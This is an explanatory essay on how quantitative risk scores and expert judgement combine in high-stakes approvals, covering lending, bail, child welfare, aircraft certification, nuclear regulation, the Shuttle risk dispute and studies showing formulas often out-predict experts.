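# Quantitative risk scores and human judgement in high-stakes approval decisions

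## What risk scores and expert reviewers do in an approval decision

A risk score is a number, produced by a stated procedure, that ranks cases by risk or estimates the probability of a bad outcome. Institutions use risk scores to help decide whether to approve something that could do serious harm, such as a loan, a course of treatment, a release from jail, a rocket launch or a new AI model. Lenders were early adopters. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, dates the first credit scoring models to more than fifty years earlier. In most high-stakes settings a person also reviews the case, and researchers and practitioners have argued for decades about how much that person should be able to change.

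### One loan, from file to outcome

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of a company in Zhejiang province, China, that lends to small businesses. A business owner applies through the lender's app, its website or a branch. A customer officer helps with the form and collects personal details and the business's financial statements. The lender's model combines these with more than 20,000 other variables, including data from the central bank's credit registry, purchased data and the applicant's spending. It produces a report recommending approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour, asks about anything unclear, and decides. Approved borrowers get a line of credit, which averaged about 162,000 yuan in 2024.

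The company's model is proprietary, but older scores illustrate the principle. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes application scoring, in which a lender gives points for length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income, then adds them up. The chapter is from the manual of another US bank regulator, the FDIC, and its text dates from 2007. The lender may also adopt an approval rule, which is fixed in advance and turns the score into an approval or a refusal. The cut-off is the score at which the decision changes, and where to set it depends on how serious wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals are. An override is a person's decision to go against the recommendation of the score or rule.

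Someone also has to define a bad outcome. According to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019), banks commonly count a loan as in default at 90 days in arrears, but the threshold ranges from 30 to 180 days and often depends on managers' discretion. A loan 100 days in arrears can therefore count as a default at one bank but not at another.

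An approval decision can go wrong if the institution approves a case that turns out badly (a false approval) or refuses one that would have turned out well (a false refusal). A lender finds out about its false approvals when the payments stop, but it almost never finds out about its false refusals, because an applicant who got no loan had no chance to repay it. Outcomes therefore exist only for approved cases. Researchers call this gap selective labels, and it makes nearly every comparison between formulas and people harder than it looks.

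### Four ways to divide the work

The Zhejiang lender has tried three of the four basic arrangements. From 2016 to 2020 it relied on judgement alone, with loan officers weighing the accounts and the owner's reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023 it used the score as a binding rule, with no human in the process. Since then it has used the score as advice. According to Chen and colleagues, the company brought loan officers back because the automated system was refusing so many applicants that the business could not grow, not because of the quality of the model's predictions. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk.

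Between advice and a binding rule lies the score as default with override. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a version of this to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. Its tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, sets out the policy. A score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household, sets the decision to "investigate". A score of 1 to 12, with every child aged seven or over, sets it to "do not investigate". Supervisors can change either setting and regularly do. (Closing a report without investigation is the approval here, so a false approval is a child whom the county leaves in danger.)

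Before 2016, Allegheny County's screeners had the records but no score. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels presumably come from applying the tool to old reports, so the figures measure how far staff departed from the score and only indirectly how often they were wrong. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as a support for professional judgement. That is fair, but a default influences decisions more than advice does, because someone has to act to undo it.

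Binding rules can be very simple. In 2010 the US housing department (HUD) proposed a minimum credit score for the mortgages that its Federal Housing Administration insures, after the insurance fund's capital had fallen below the legal minimum (HUD, 2010). Under an older HUD handbook, a borrower scoring below 500 could not get the insurance, and a borrower scoring between 500 and 579 could borrow at most 90% of the property's value. This rule had exceptions for certain programmes and for people with too little credit history to score.

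One institution may use several arrangements at once. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) examined a month of loan restructuring requests from a large bank's business customers. The bank used an algorithm alone to decide the 64,950 simplest of about 95,000 requests, and sent most of the rest to its 30 full-time credit officers.

### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

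*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in the criminal courts, provides a simple framework for what a person might add to a formula's prediction. Let Y be the outcome and X the recorded facts. The formula's prediction, f(X), depends only on X. The person's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that nobody entered in the data and ε for striking cues that have little or no predictive value for the outcome.

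The loan officers in Zhejiang often wrote comments containing information that the risk score did not include. One officer noted that the applicant's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another had learned that an applicant was using credit from a supply-chain company, with transactions of around 50 million yuan a year, and that the online credit report did not show the details.

Irrelevant cues also affect approvals. Cortes, Duchin and Sosyura (2016), in *Clouded judgment*, found that loan officers approve more credit on sunny days, and that the effect is stronger where officers have more discretion and the review is less automated. In Baer and Schnall's data, a typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 am and about 32% between 1 and 2 pm. Individual officers also differed widely, even after the researchers controlled for the recorded features of each loan. Unwanted variation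 in judgements of the same case, whether between people or in one person at different times, is called noise. Some of the gap between officers may reflect U or the way the bank shared out its cases rather than noise, but these are less likely to explain the effect of sunshine.

X is what somebody recorded, which may not be accurate. For example, the FDIC points out that when a bank fails to report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model may substitute the highest past balance, which makes the customer look closer to the limit and can lower the score. f and g can also differ on identical facts, because people weigh recorded facts differently from a formula, and not always well. A person with access to U therefore has more information, but noise and poor weighting may cancel out that advantage. Determining which effect is larger requires data from each setting, because the framework doesn't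 settle it.

A decision can depend on more than predicted risk. When passing sentence, a judge may consider deterrence and just punishment as well as the risk of a new offence, so a judge who departs from a risk score may still agree with the forecast.

### How to tell whether a score is any good

Accuracy, the share of cases that a score gets right, is the obvious measure of a score but is close to useless when the harm is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants would default. A lender that approves everybody is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%, but prevents no defaults. Now suppose the lender uses a score and refuses 100 applicants, 30 of whom would have defaulted. It avoids 30 of the 50 bad loans but wrongly refuses 70 people, so its accuracy falls to 91%. Many lenders would still prefer the second result. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the harm gets rarer and more serious.

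Researchers therefore more often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a score ranks cases without fixing any cut-off. The AUC is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen case that went badly as riskier than a randomly chosen case that went well. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had scores of 30% and 10%, and three who repaid had scores of 20%, 5% and 5%. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The score ranks five of them correctly but rates the 10% defaulter as less risky than the 20% repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

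Real scores usually do worse than the toy example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial release tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Baer and Schnall describe an AUC of 0.724 as comparable to that of the underwriting models their bank used. At 0.7, a score ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round, compared with five in ten by chance.

The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. If all five scores in the example were halved, the ranking would stay the same and the AUC would still be 0.83, but the lender would expect half as many defaults. Halving the scores changes their calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When scores are well calibrated, about 10% of the cases scored at 10% go wrong. Well-calibrated scores can still be no help in telling applicants apart. If all 1,000 applicants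 got a score of 5%, the calibration would be perfect, but the AUC would be 0.5.

Consumer credit scores rank borrowers by risk but don't give their probability of default. The FICO score, the best-known one in the United States, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a safer borrower. When the credit bureaus launched a rival in 2006, they used a scale from 501 to 990, so the same person could get a higher number without being any safer. To use such a score as a probability, a lender has to look up how often people in each band defaulted, and borrowers within a band can differ widely in risk. *Credit Scores* (2024) compared the standard bands with an alternative model. Among borrowers in the standard "subprime" band, the default rate was 17% for those the model rated one step safer and 48% for those it also rated subprime. Very few studies of criminal justice tools report calibration,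 which is a serious omission if judges read "high risk" as a statement about the individual defendant.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about risk scores often conflate three claims: that the score predicts the outcome, that it predicts better than people do, and that decisions improve when people are given it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist on keeping these claims apart, because one can be true while the next is false.

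The Public Safety Assessment, a score that US courts use for pretrial release, shows why. It is among the tools in the review with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so it does have predictive power. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested the other two claims in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the score's recommendation, either release on a signature or cash bail, in a randomly chosen subset of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

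Selective labels would normally prevent such a comparison, since nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment solves this by making the share of arrestees who would stay out of trouble on a signature the same in both groups, apart from chance. Researchers can count the ones who were released on a signature, but not the ones who were given unnecessary bail. Since the two add up to the same share in both groups, if the score raised the share released on a signature by two percentage points, it must have lowered the share given unnecessary bail by two points. Researchers can therefore measure the change in false refusals without knowing the total number.

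Seeing the recommendation did not measurably change the judge's overall error rate. The judge agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often when it was provided, but still went against it in about 30% of cases. The score also did not look better than the judge when the researchers compared the two directly. Following it in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail, with no clear difference in the number of people released and then rearrested. The judge's decisions are clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.8 times as bad as a release that ends in a rearrest, which is a value judgement. These interim data come from one county and concern one fairly crude score. Other researchers, using a more sophisticated model and a different set of bail cases, have found large potential gains over judges.

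A risk score can also fail to improve outcomes because of how people use it, as happened in Virginia. The state introduced risk scores for sentencing to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that judges who followed the tool consistently would have imposed less prison time, with slightly more reoffending, which was roughly what the legislature had wanted. (The estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which cannot be checked because of selective labels.) Judges did respond to the scores but, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises the findings, they were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety did not appear. People may also respond to some scores and not others.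 In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that staff disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. The opposite failure, automation bias, in which people follow the advice instead of checking for themselves, could also keep a score from improving outcomes.

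A no to one question doesn't imply a no to the next either. A score that predicts worse than an expert can still help that expert, if it corrects the noise in the expert's judgement and the expert supplies the unrecorded facts. Some writers liken the three questions to the phases of a drug trial, but this is a little misleading because a drug that fails one phase doesn't go on to the next. The score might have helped in this way in Dane County, and it took a trial to find out that it hadn't.

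A lender moving away from full automation needs to know whether adding a person improves on the score. In Zhejiang, 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024 were ones the model had recommended refusing. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each approved loan with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. The officers did better on 52% of loans, but heavy losses on some loans made their average result worse by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Where the model had recommended refusal, the calculation still assumes a loan at the amount and rate listed in the model's report, even though following the recommendation would have meant no loan. The comparison is therefore a better test of the terms the officers set than of their decision to approve. The data also exclude the applicants they turned away.

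## How a risk estimate is turned into a yes or no

A lender may accept a 5% chance of default on a loan with a high interest rate, but a 5% chance of a crash would ground any airliner. To turn a risk estimate into a decision, an institution also has to settle how much it gains when an approved case turns out well and how much it loses when one turns out badly.

### Deriving the cut-off

Let B be the gain from an approval that turns out well, L the loss from one that turns out badly, and p the probability that it turns out badly. Count a refusal as zero. The expected value of approving, meaning the average result over many such cases, is

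(1 − p)B − pL

Approving beats refusing when this is above zero, which happens when

p < B/(B + L)

The lender approves a loan if the estimated probability of default is below a cut-off. If it earns 1 on each good loan and loses 19 on each default, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. At exactly 5%, the expected gain (0.95 × 1) and the expected loss (0.05 × 19) are both 0.95, so the lender has no reason to prefer either decision. At 3% it expects to gain 0.40 per loan, and at 8% it expects to lose 0.60.

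This only works if p is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the true probability. Suppose the true risk is twice the stated risk. A case at the cut-off then has a 10% chance of going wrong, and its expected value is 0.90 − 1.90 = −1.0 instead of zero. The lender loses money, on average, on the cases it approves with a stated risk between 2.5% and 5%. It can fix this by lowering its cut-off to a stated risk of 2.5%, but only after enough approved loans have gone bad to reveal the error.

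Giving a refusal a value of zero makes more sense for a lender than for a court or a hospital, because a defendant held in jail may lose a job and a patient refused treatment may deteriorate. If a refusal does harm R, the cut-off becomes (B + R)/(B + L). With R = 1, the cut-off in the example doubles to 10%.

### The value judgement in the cut-off

A lender can estimate B and L from its accounts, but a judge deciding whether to release someone has no such records. B includes the person's liberty and L includes harm to a possible victim, and reasonable people weigh these differently. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. They ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high.

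By the same formula, a cut-off of c makes sense only if L/B, the loss from a bad release divided by the gain from a good one, equals (1 − c)/c. A court that detains everyone above 45% is treating the loss as about 1.2 times the gain. At 35% the ratio is about 1.9, and at 20% it is 4. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" can't see this ratio. Whoever set the cut-off for that label made the value judgement, and a judge who simply follows the label adopts it, perhaps without noticing.

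Even in lending, the formula does not specify whose gains and losses count. A bank's B and L normally exclude the effect of a default on the borrower. The formula also treats one enormous loss as equivalent to many small losses with the same total, which is a poor assumption if the single loss would bankrupt the bank.

### Probabilities fitted to outcomes and probabilities built from models

A lender with thousands of old loans can use them to check the calibration of its score. Nobody can do this for the meltdown of a new reactor or the first flight of a new rocket. A white paper in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (1999) makes the same distinction. Data may exist on how often workers are accidentally overexposed to radiation, but there may be little or none on damage to a reactor core, so analysts have to predict how likely it is.

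In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the ways a system could fail, estimate the probability of each from the failure rates of the system's parts, and add up the results. The resulting percentage looks just like one from a credit model, but its calibration is mostly unknown.

### A fault tree with two components

A fault tree is a standard tool for combining the probabilities of individual failures into one risk estimate. The analyst puts the bad outcome at the top and works down through its possible causes until reaching failures whose rates are known. If several failures must happen together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

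Suppose an aircraft has a flight control with a main unit and a backup, and losing both would make it crash. The main unit fails once per million flight hours. The backup can fail unnoticed until the next inspection, and the chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it is 1 in 1,000. The tree has one AND gate, so the result is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe, gives these figures for a simple two-failure case.

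The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the backup is no more likely to be not working when the main unit fails than at any other time. Suppose both units draw on the same power supply, which fails once per 100 million flight hours. The analyst should add this failure to the tree through an OR gate, which raises the total to 11 in a billion, 11 times the first answer. Making both units ten times as reliable would now reduce the total by only about 9%, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared supply.

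Fluid leaks, local fires, maintenance errors and a sensor that feeds several systems can all disable a main unit and its backup together. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, so the FAA doesn't rely on analysts to estimate the probability of these shared causes correctly. The shared power supply would fail this test at any failure rate.

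### Aircraft certification and the one-in-a-billion standard

The FAA's numerical limits get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. A "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which may kill a small number of people, is limited to about once in 10 million flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", or about once in a billion flight hours. A very small cut-off is roughly the benefit of flying divided by the loss from a failure (B/L). If the benefit is fixed, these limits imply that each category is about 100 times as bad as the one before.

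The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic aircraft failure comes from the British authorities' work on certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft certified under its combination of numbers and design rules have been acceptably safe in service. This record is a good reason to keep the numbers and rules together, but it is weak evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure itself.

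A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft, so no test programme could confirm a failure rate of one per billion flight hours for a new design. The FAA therefore treats the calculation as a supplement to engineering judgement. Meeting the target rate is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For simple, conventional equipment, the FAA may accept experienced judgement without a numerical estimate.

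The calculation also largely leaves out the crew. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analyst may assume that the pilots respond correctly. This assumption sets the chance of a mistake at zero, which is hard to reconcile with a target of one in a billion.

### Nuclear power: risk-informed, not risk-based

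The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a decision "risk-based" if it rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and "risk-informed" if the regulator considers those results alongside other factors. It endorses risk-informed decisions and rejects risk-based ones because, it says, risk assessments for reactors are too uncertain. For example, an assessment may be incomplete, since the calculated total leaves out any accident that nobody thought of, however likely it is.

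The main safeguard against such gaps is defence in depth, the use of successive layers of protection so that safety never depends wholly on one. A purely risk-based regulator might let an operator remove a layer that contributes little according to the model. A risk-informed regulator can keep the layer in case the model is wrong. The NRC also uses risk assessments to identify requirements that are more conservative than necessary, so the risk-informed approach isn't always stricter. The approach has no formula for how much weight the risk estimate should get, so an applicant can't work out the decision in advance.

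The NRC's new optional licensing framework for reactors, which took effect on 29 April 2026, is also risk-informed, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

The record of reactor accidents supports its caution. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the first full-scale reactor risk assessment, published in 1975, with what happened later. The assessment predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Three occurred worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. The prediction was for American reactors, and three events are not many, but if the predicted rate had held worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents in that period would have been about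 4%. Benjamin and colleagues also point out that two of the three involved causes that the models had left out: inadequate control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and unanticipated operator actions at Chernobyl.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

A well-known dispute over a modelled risk followed the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, and wrote an appendix to its report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the appendix, found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

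A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

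Feynman made a rough estimate of the risk from the main engines using little data. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known faults that had not been fixed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the total risk from the engines at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman put the risk of a whole flight at around one percent.

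The Shuttle flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, both with their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled the argument over whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, because a run of 24 successes has a 79% chance at the higher risk and is almost certain at the lower one. The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's late risk model, which incorporated 30 years of flight experience, to reconstruct the risk at earlier dates. In this reconstruction, the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and came down substantially only after the two accidents. According to Benjamin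 and colleagues, it put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. At that level, 24 successes in a row would have had only about a 12% chance, so either NASA was fairly lucky or the figure is somewhat high. The figure also comes from a model whose builders knew which parts had failed.

### Is an uncertain number better than none?

The Shuttle dispute gives some support to both answers. Feynman could show that the managers' estimate was absurd because they had stated it as a number. If they had only called the Shuttle "very safe", nobody could have worked out the 300 years or discovered that they and their engineers disagreed by a factor of a thousand. Declining to give a number doesn't remove the need for one, because anyone who approves a launch is acting as if p were below the cut-off.

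In March 2026 NASA's managers declined to give a risk figure for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the moon. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the agency had put the chance of losing the capsule on the previous, uncrewed flight at 1 in 125. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, said of such figures, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". The rocket had flown only once, so there was little data. Yet he also suggested a rough range, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2, for the chance that the mission would not go exactly to plan.

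Honeycutt had reason to worry about false authority. Benjamin and colleagues list earlier Shuttle risk studies with estimates from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, so a manager who wanted a reassuring figure could find one. Feynman describes a formula that NASA used to predict how deeply hot gas would erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Analysts had fitted it to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve. The designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, but officials still took comfort from the formula.

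On balance, the case for giving a number seems stronger, provided that it comes with its range and assumptions. The uncertainty matters more when the range includes the cut-off. If the cut-off is 5%, an estimate of between 0.1% and 1% is enough for approval, despite the tenfold range. An estimate of between 1% and 20% doesn't settle the decision, and reporting only a middle value of 4% would hide that. False authority does most damage when a single figure just below the cut-off is enough to secure approval. The FAA's approach reduces this danger because the agency can reject a design if its calculated probability is too high, but can't approve it on the basis of a low probability alone.

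Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding an explicit margin for risks that the analysts have missed. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, heavy time pressure and managers who rank cost or schedule at least as high as safety, they propose a margin of about four times the calculated risk. The true risk would then be about five times the calculated risk, so meeting a limit of 1 in 100 would require a calculated risk of 1 in 500 or less. For a system that has flown 125 times and whose failure rate has levelled off, the margin is zero. These ratios come from a handful of programmes, mostly in spaceflight, and are very rough, but a regulator that adds no margin for a new system is assuming that its analysts have missed no risks.

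## Why formulas usually predict better than experts

Lenders, hospitals and parole boards, unlike NASA, have thousands of old cases, and researchers have used such records for almost a century to compare formulas with experts. In a typical study, the formula and the experts predict the same outcomes, and researchers count how often each was right. The formula usually does at least as well as the experts, often with less information.

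### Early comparisons and Meehl's review

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions but left many cases undecided. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, the skill a parole board needs to avoid false approvals. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call Burgess's study the earliest such comparison they know of.

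In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. They had each student's high school record and aptitude score, plus other test results, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only the high school record and aptitude score predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and predicted men's grades better.

By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in their head. In statistical (or "mechanical") prediction, a fixed procedure combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found only one study in which the clinicians did better, and it later turned out to contain a statistical error. In all the others, the formula matched or beat the clinicians.

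### Crude formulas and models of the judge

A formula doesn't have to be very good to predict better than experts. A linear model is a formula that multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predicted past outcomes, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition, or are all equal.

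Dawes tested both kinds of model on psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He used entrance exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict the ratings that faculty would later give 111 students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The proper model reached 0.38 on students whose data were not used to set its weights. The model with equal weights reached 0.48.

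This example is weaker evidence against the committee than it looks. The committee had changed its rating scale, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the 0.19 correlation. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55. The sample also contains only students the committee had admitted, presumably with fairly high ratings, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower the correlation. The success of equal weights doesn't depend on the committee's result, though. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, and Dawes reports that a model with fitted weights needs 15 to 20 past cases for each fact it uses before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do.

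Even cruder formulas can work. Dawes and a colleague subtracted how often couples argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, 28 had sex at least as often as they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. People still had to choose what to count and know which of the two was a good sign.

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that a formula built to imitate an expert can predict better than the expert. To build one, a researcher takes the expert's predictions for many cases and finds the weights that best reproduce them, ignoring the real outcomes. Goldberg did this for 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated.

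The model applies the expert's own average weights the same way every time, which the expert doesn't do. It contains only those weights, so better information can't explain its success.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a study of lending. Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, a difference of roughly one firm. Goldberg rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the models then beat their officers. Both analyses are defensible, so the officers and their models were probably about equally good.

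### Bias, noise and the squared error

A simple equation explains how a copy can beat the original. Suppose somebody estimates the same risk many times. Bias is the average error, and noise here is the spread (the standard deviation) of the estimates around their own average. Then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 30%. An expert's estimates are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points because they vary with the day and with which detail the expert notices. Their mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0² + 10² = 100. A formula that always gives 35% is never exactly right, but its mean squared error is only 5² + 0² = 25. Goldberg's models keep the expert's bias but remove the random variation.

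The formula in the example would be less accurate than the expert if its bias were more than 10 points. It would also be less accurate than the average of five or more equally good experts who estimated independently, because averaging reduces noise. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that the experts share, but a constant bias is easier to find and correct once outcomes are known.

A smaller squared error also doesn't guarantee a better decision in every case. Suppose the court releases people whose estimated risk is below 40%. The formula always releases a defendant whose true risk is 30%, while the expert, if the estimates follow a bell curve, wrongly jails that person 16% of the time. But bias does the most damage just beside the cut-off. For a defendant whose true risk is 37%, the formula gives an estimate of 42% and wrongly jails them every time, while the expert does so only 38% of the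 time.

There is good evidence that experts' judgements are noisy. Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' recorded observations did predict survival.

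Grove and Meehl describe a similar result from 1941 for schizophrenic patients about to have electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale predicted the right category of outcome for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. Many of the items were vague impressions that psychiatrists formed anyway. The staff also judged the outcomes, which probably raised their score.

Combining facts is hard partly because they come in different units. Dawes asks how to compare an applicant with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that strength on one measure should offset weakness on the other, but few know by how much. People may deal with this by ignoring most of the facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a bail experiment in which a rule with just two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the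 participants.

An expert might depart from a fixed set of weights, for example by giving a candidate's job history more weight after an interview showed that it mattered more than usual. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reports that earlier research found little or no predictive power in such departures. If they were mostly insights, a model that always applied the expert's usual weights would predict worse than the expert. Some may be real insights, but the departures are too noisy overall to improve the expert's predictions.

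### How large is the advantage?

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared the accuracy of formulas and experts. The best known, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with experts ranging from social workers to medical specialists. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The pattern was the same regardless of the experts' experience.

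Grove and Meehl had earlier summarised these results in a single count. The formula clearly won in 64 studies (47%), the expert clearly won in 8 (6%), and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear win meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Both percentages are at the end of their ranges most favourable to formulas. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that experts often had, which is plausible, although Meehl was defending his own thesis.

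*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In its most rigorous set of comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners.

Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what happened later.

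| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap is widest for job performance, but even there the formula leaves most of the variation unexplained. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation each prediction accounts for, which is about 19% for the formula and 8% for the expert. The gap for "other academic outcomes" is negligible, and in one study in that group, with 38 students, the correlation was 0.74 for the faculty's ratings and 0.54 for the formula. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for weights fitted to small samples, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

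In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and in the rest they had the same information, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they lost. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview, which counts against the view that human judgement is most useful when the expert meets the applicant.

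These studies provide less evidence about rare facts that no formula would include, because an average over ordinary cases can hide a few in which the expert was right for a good reason.

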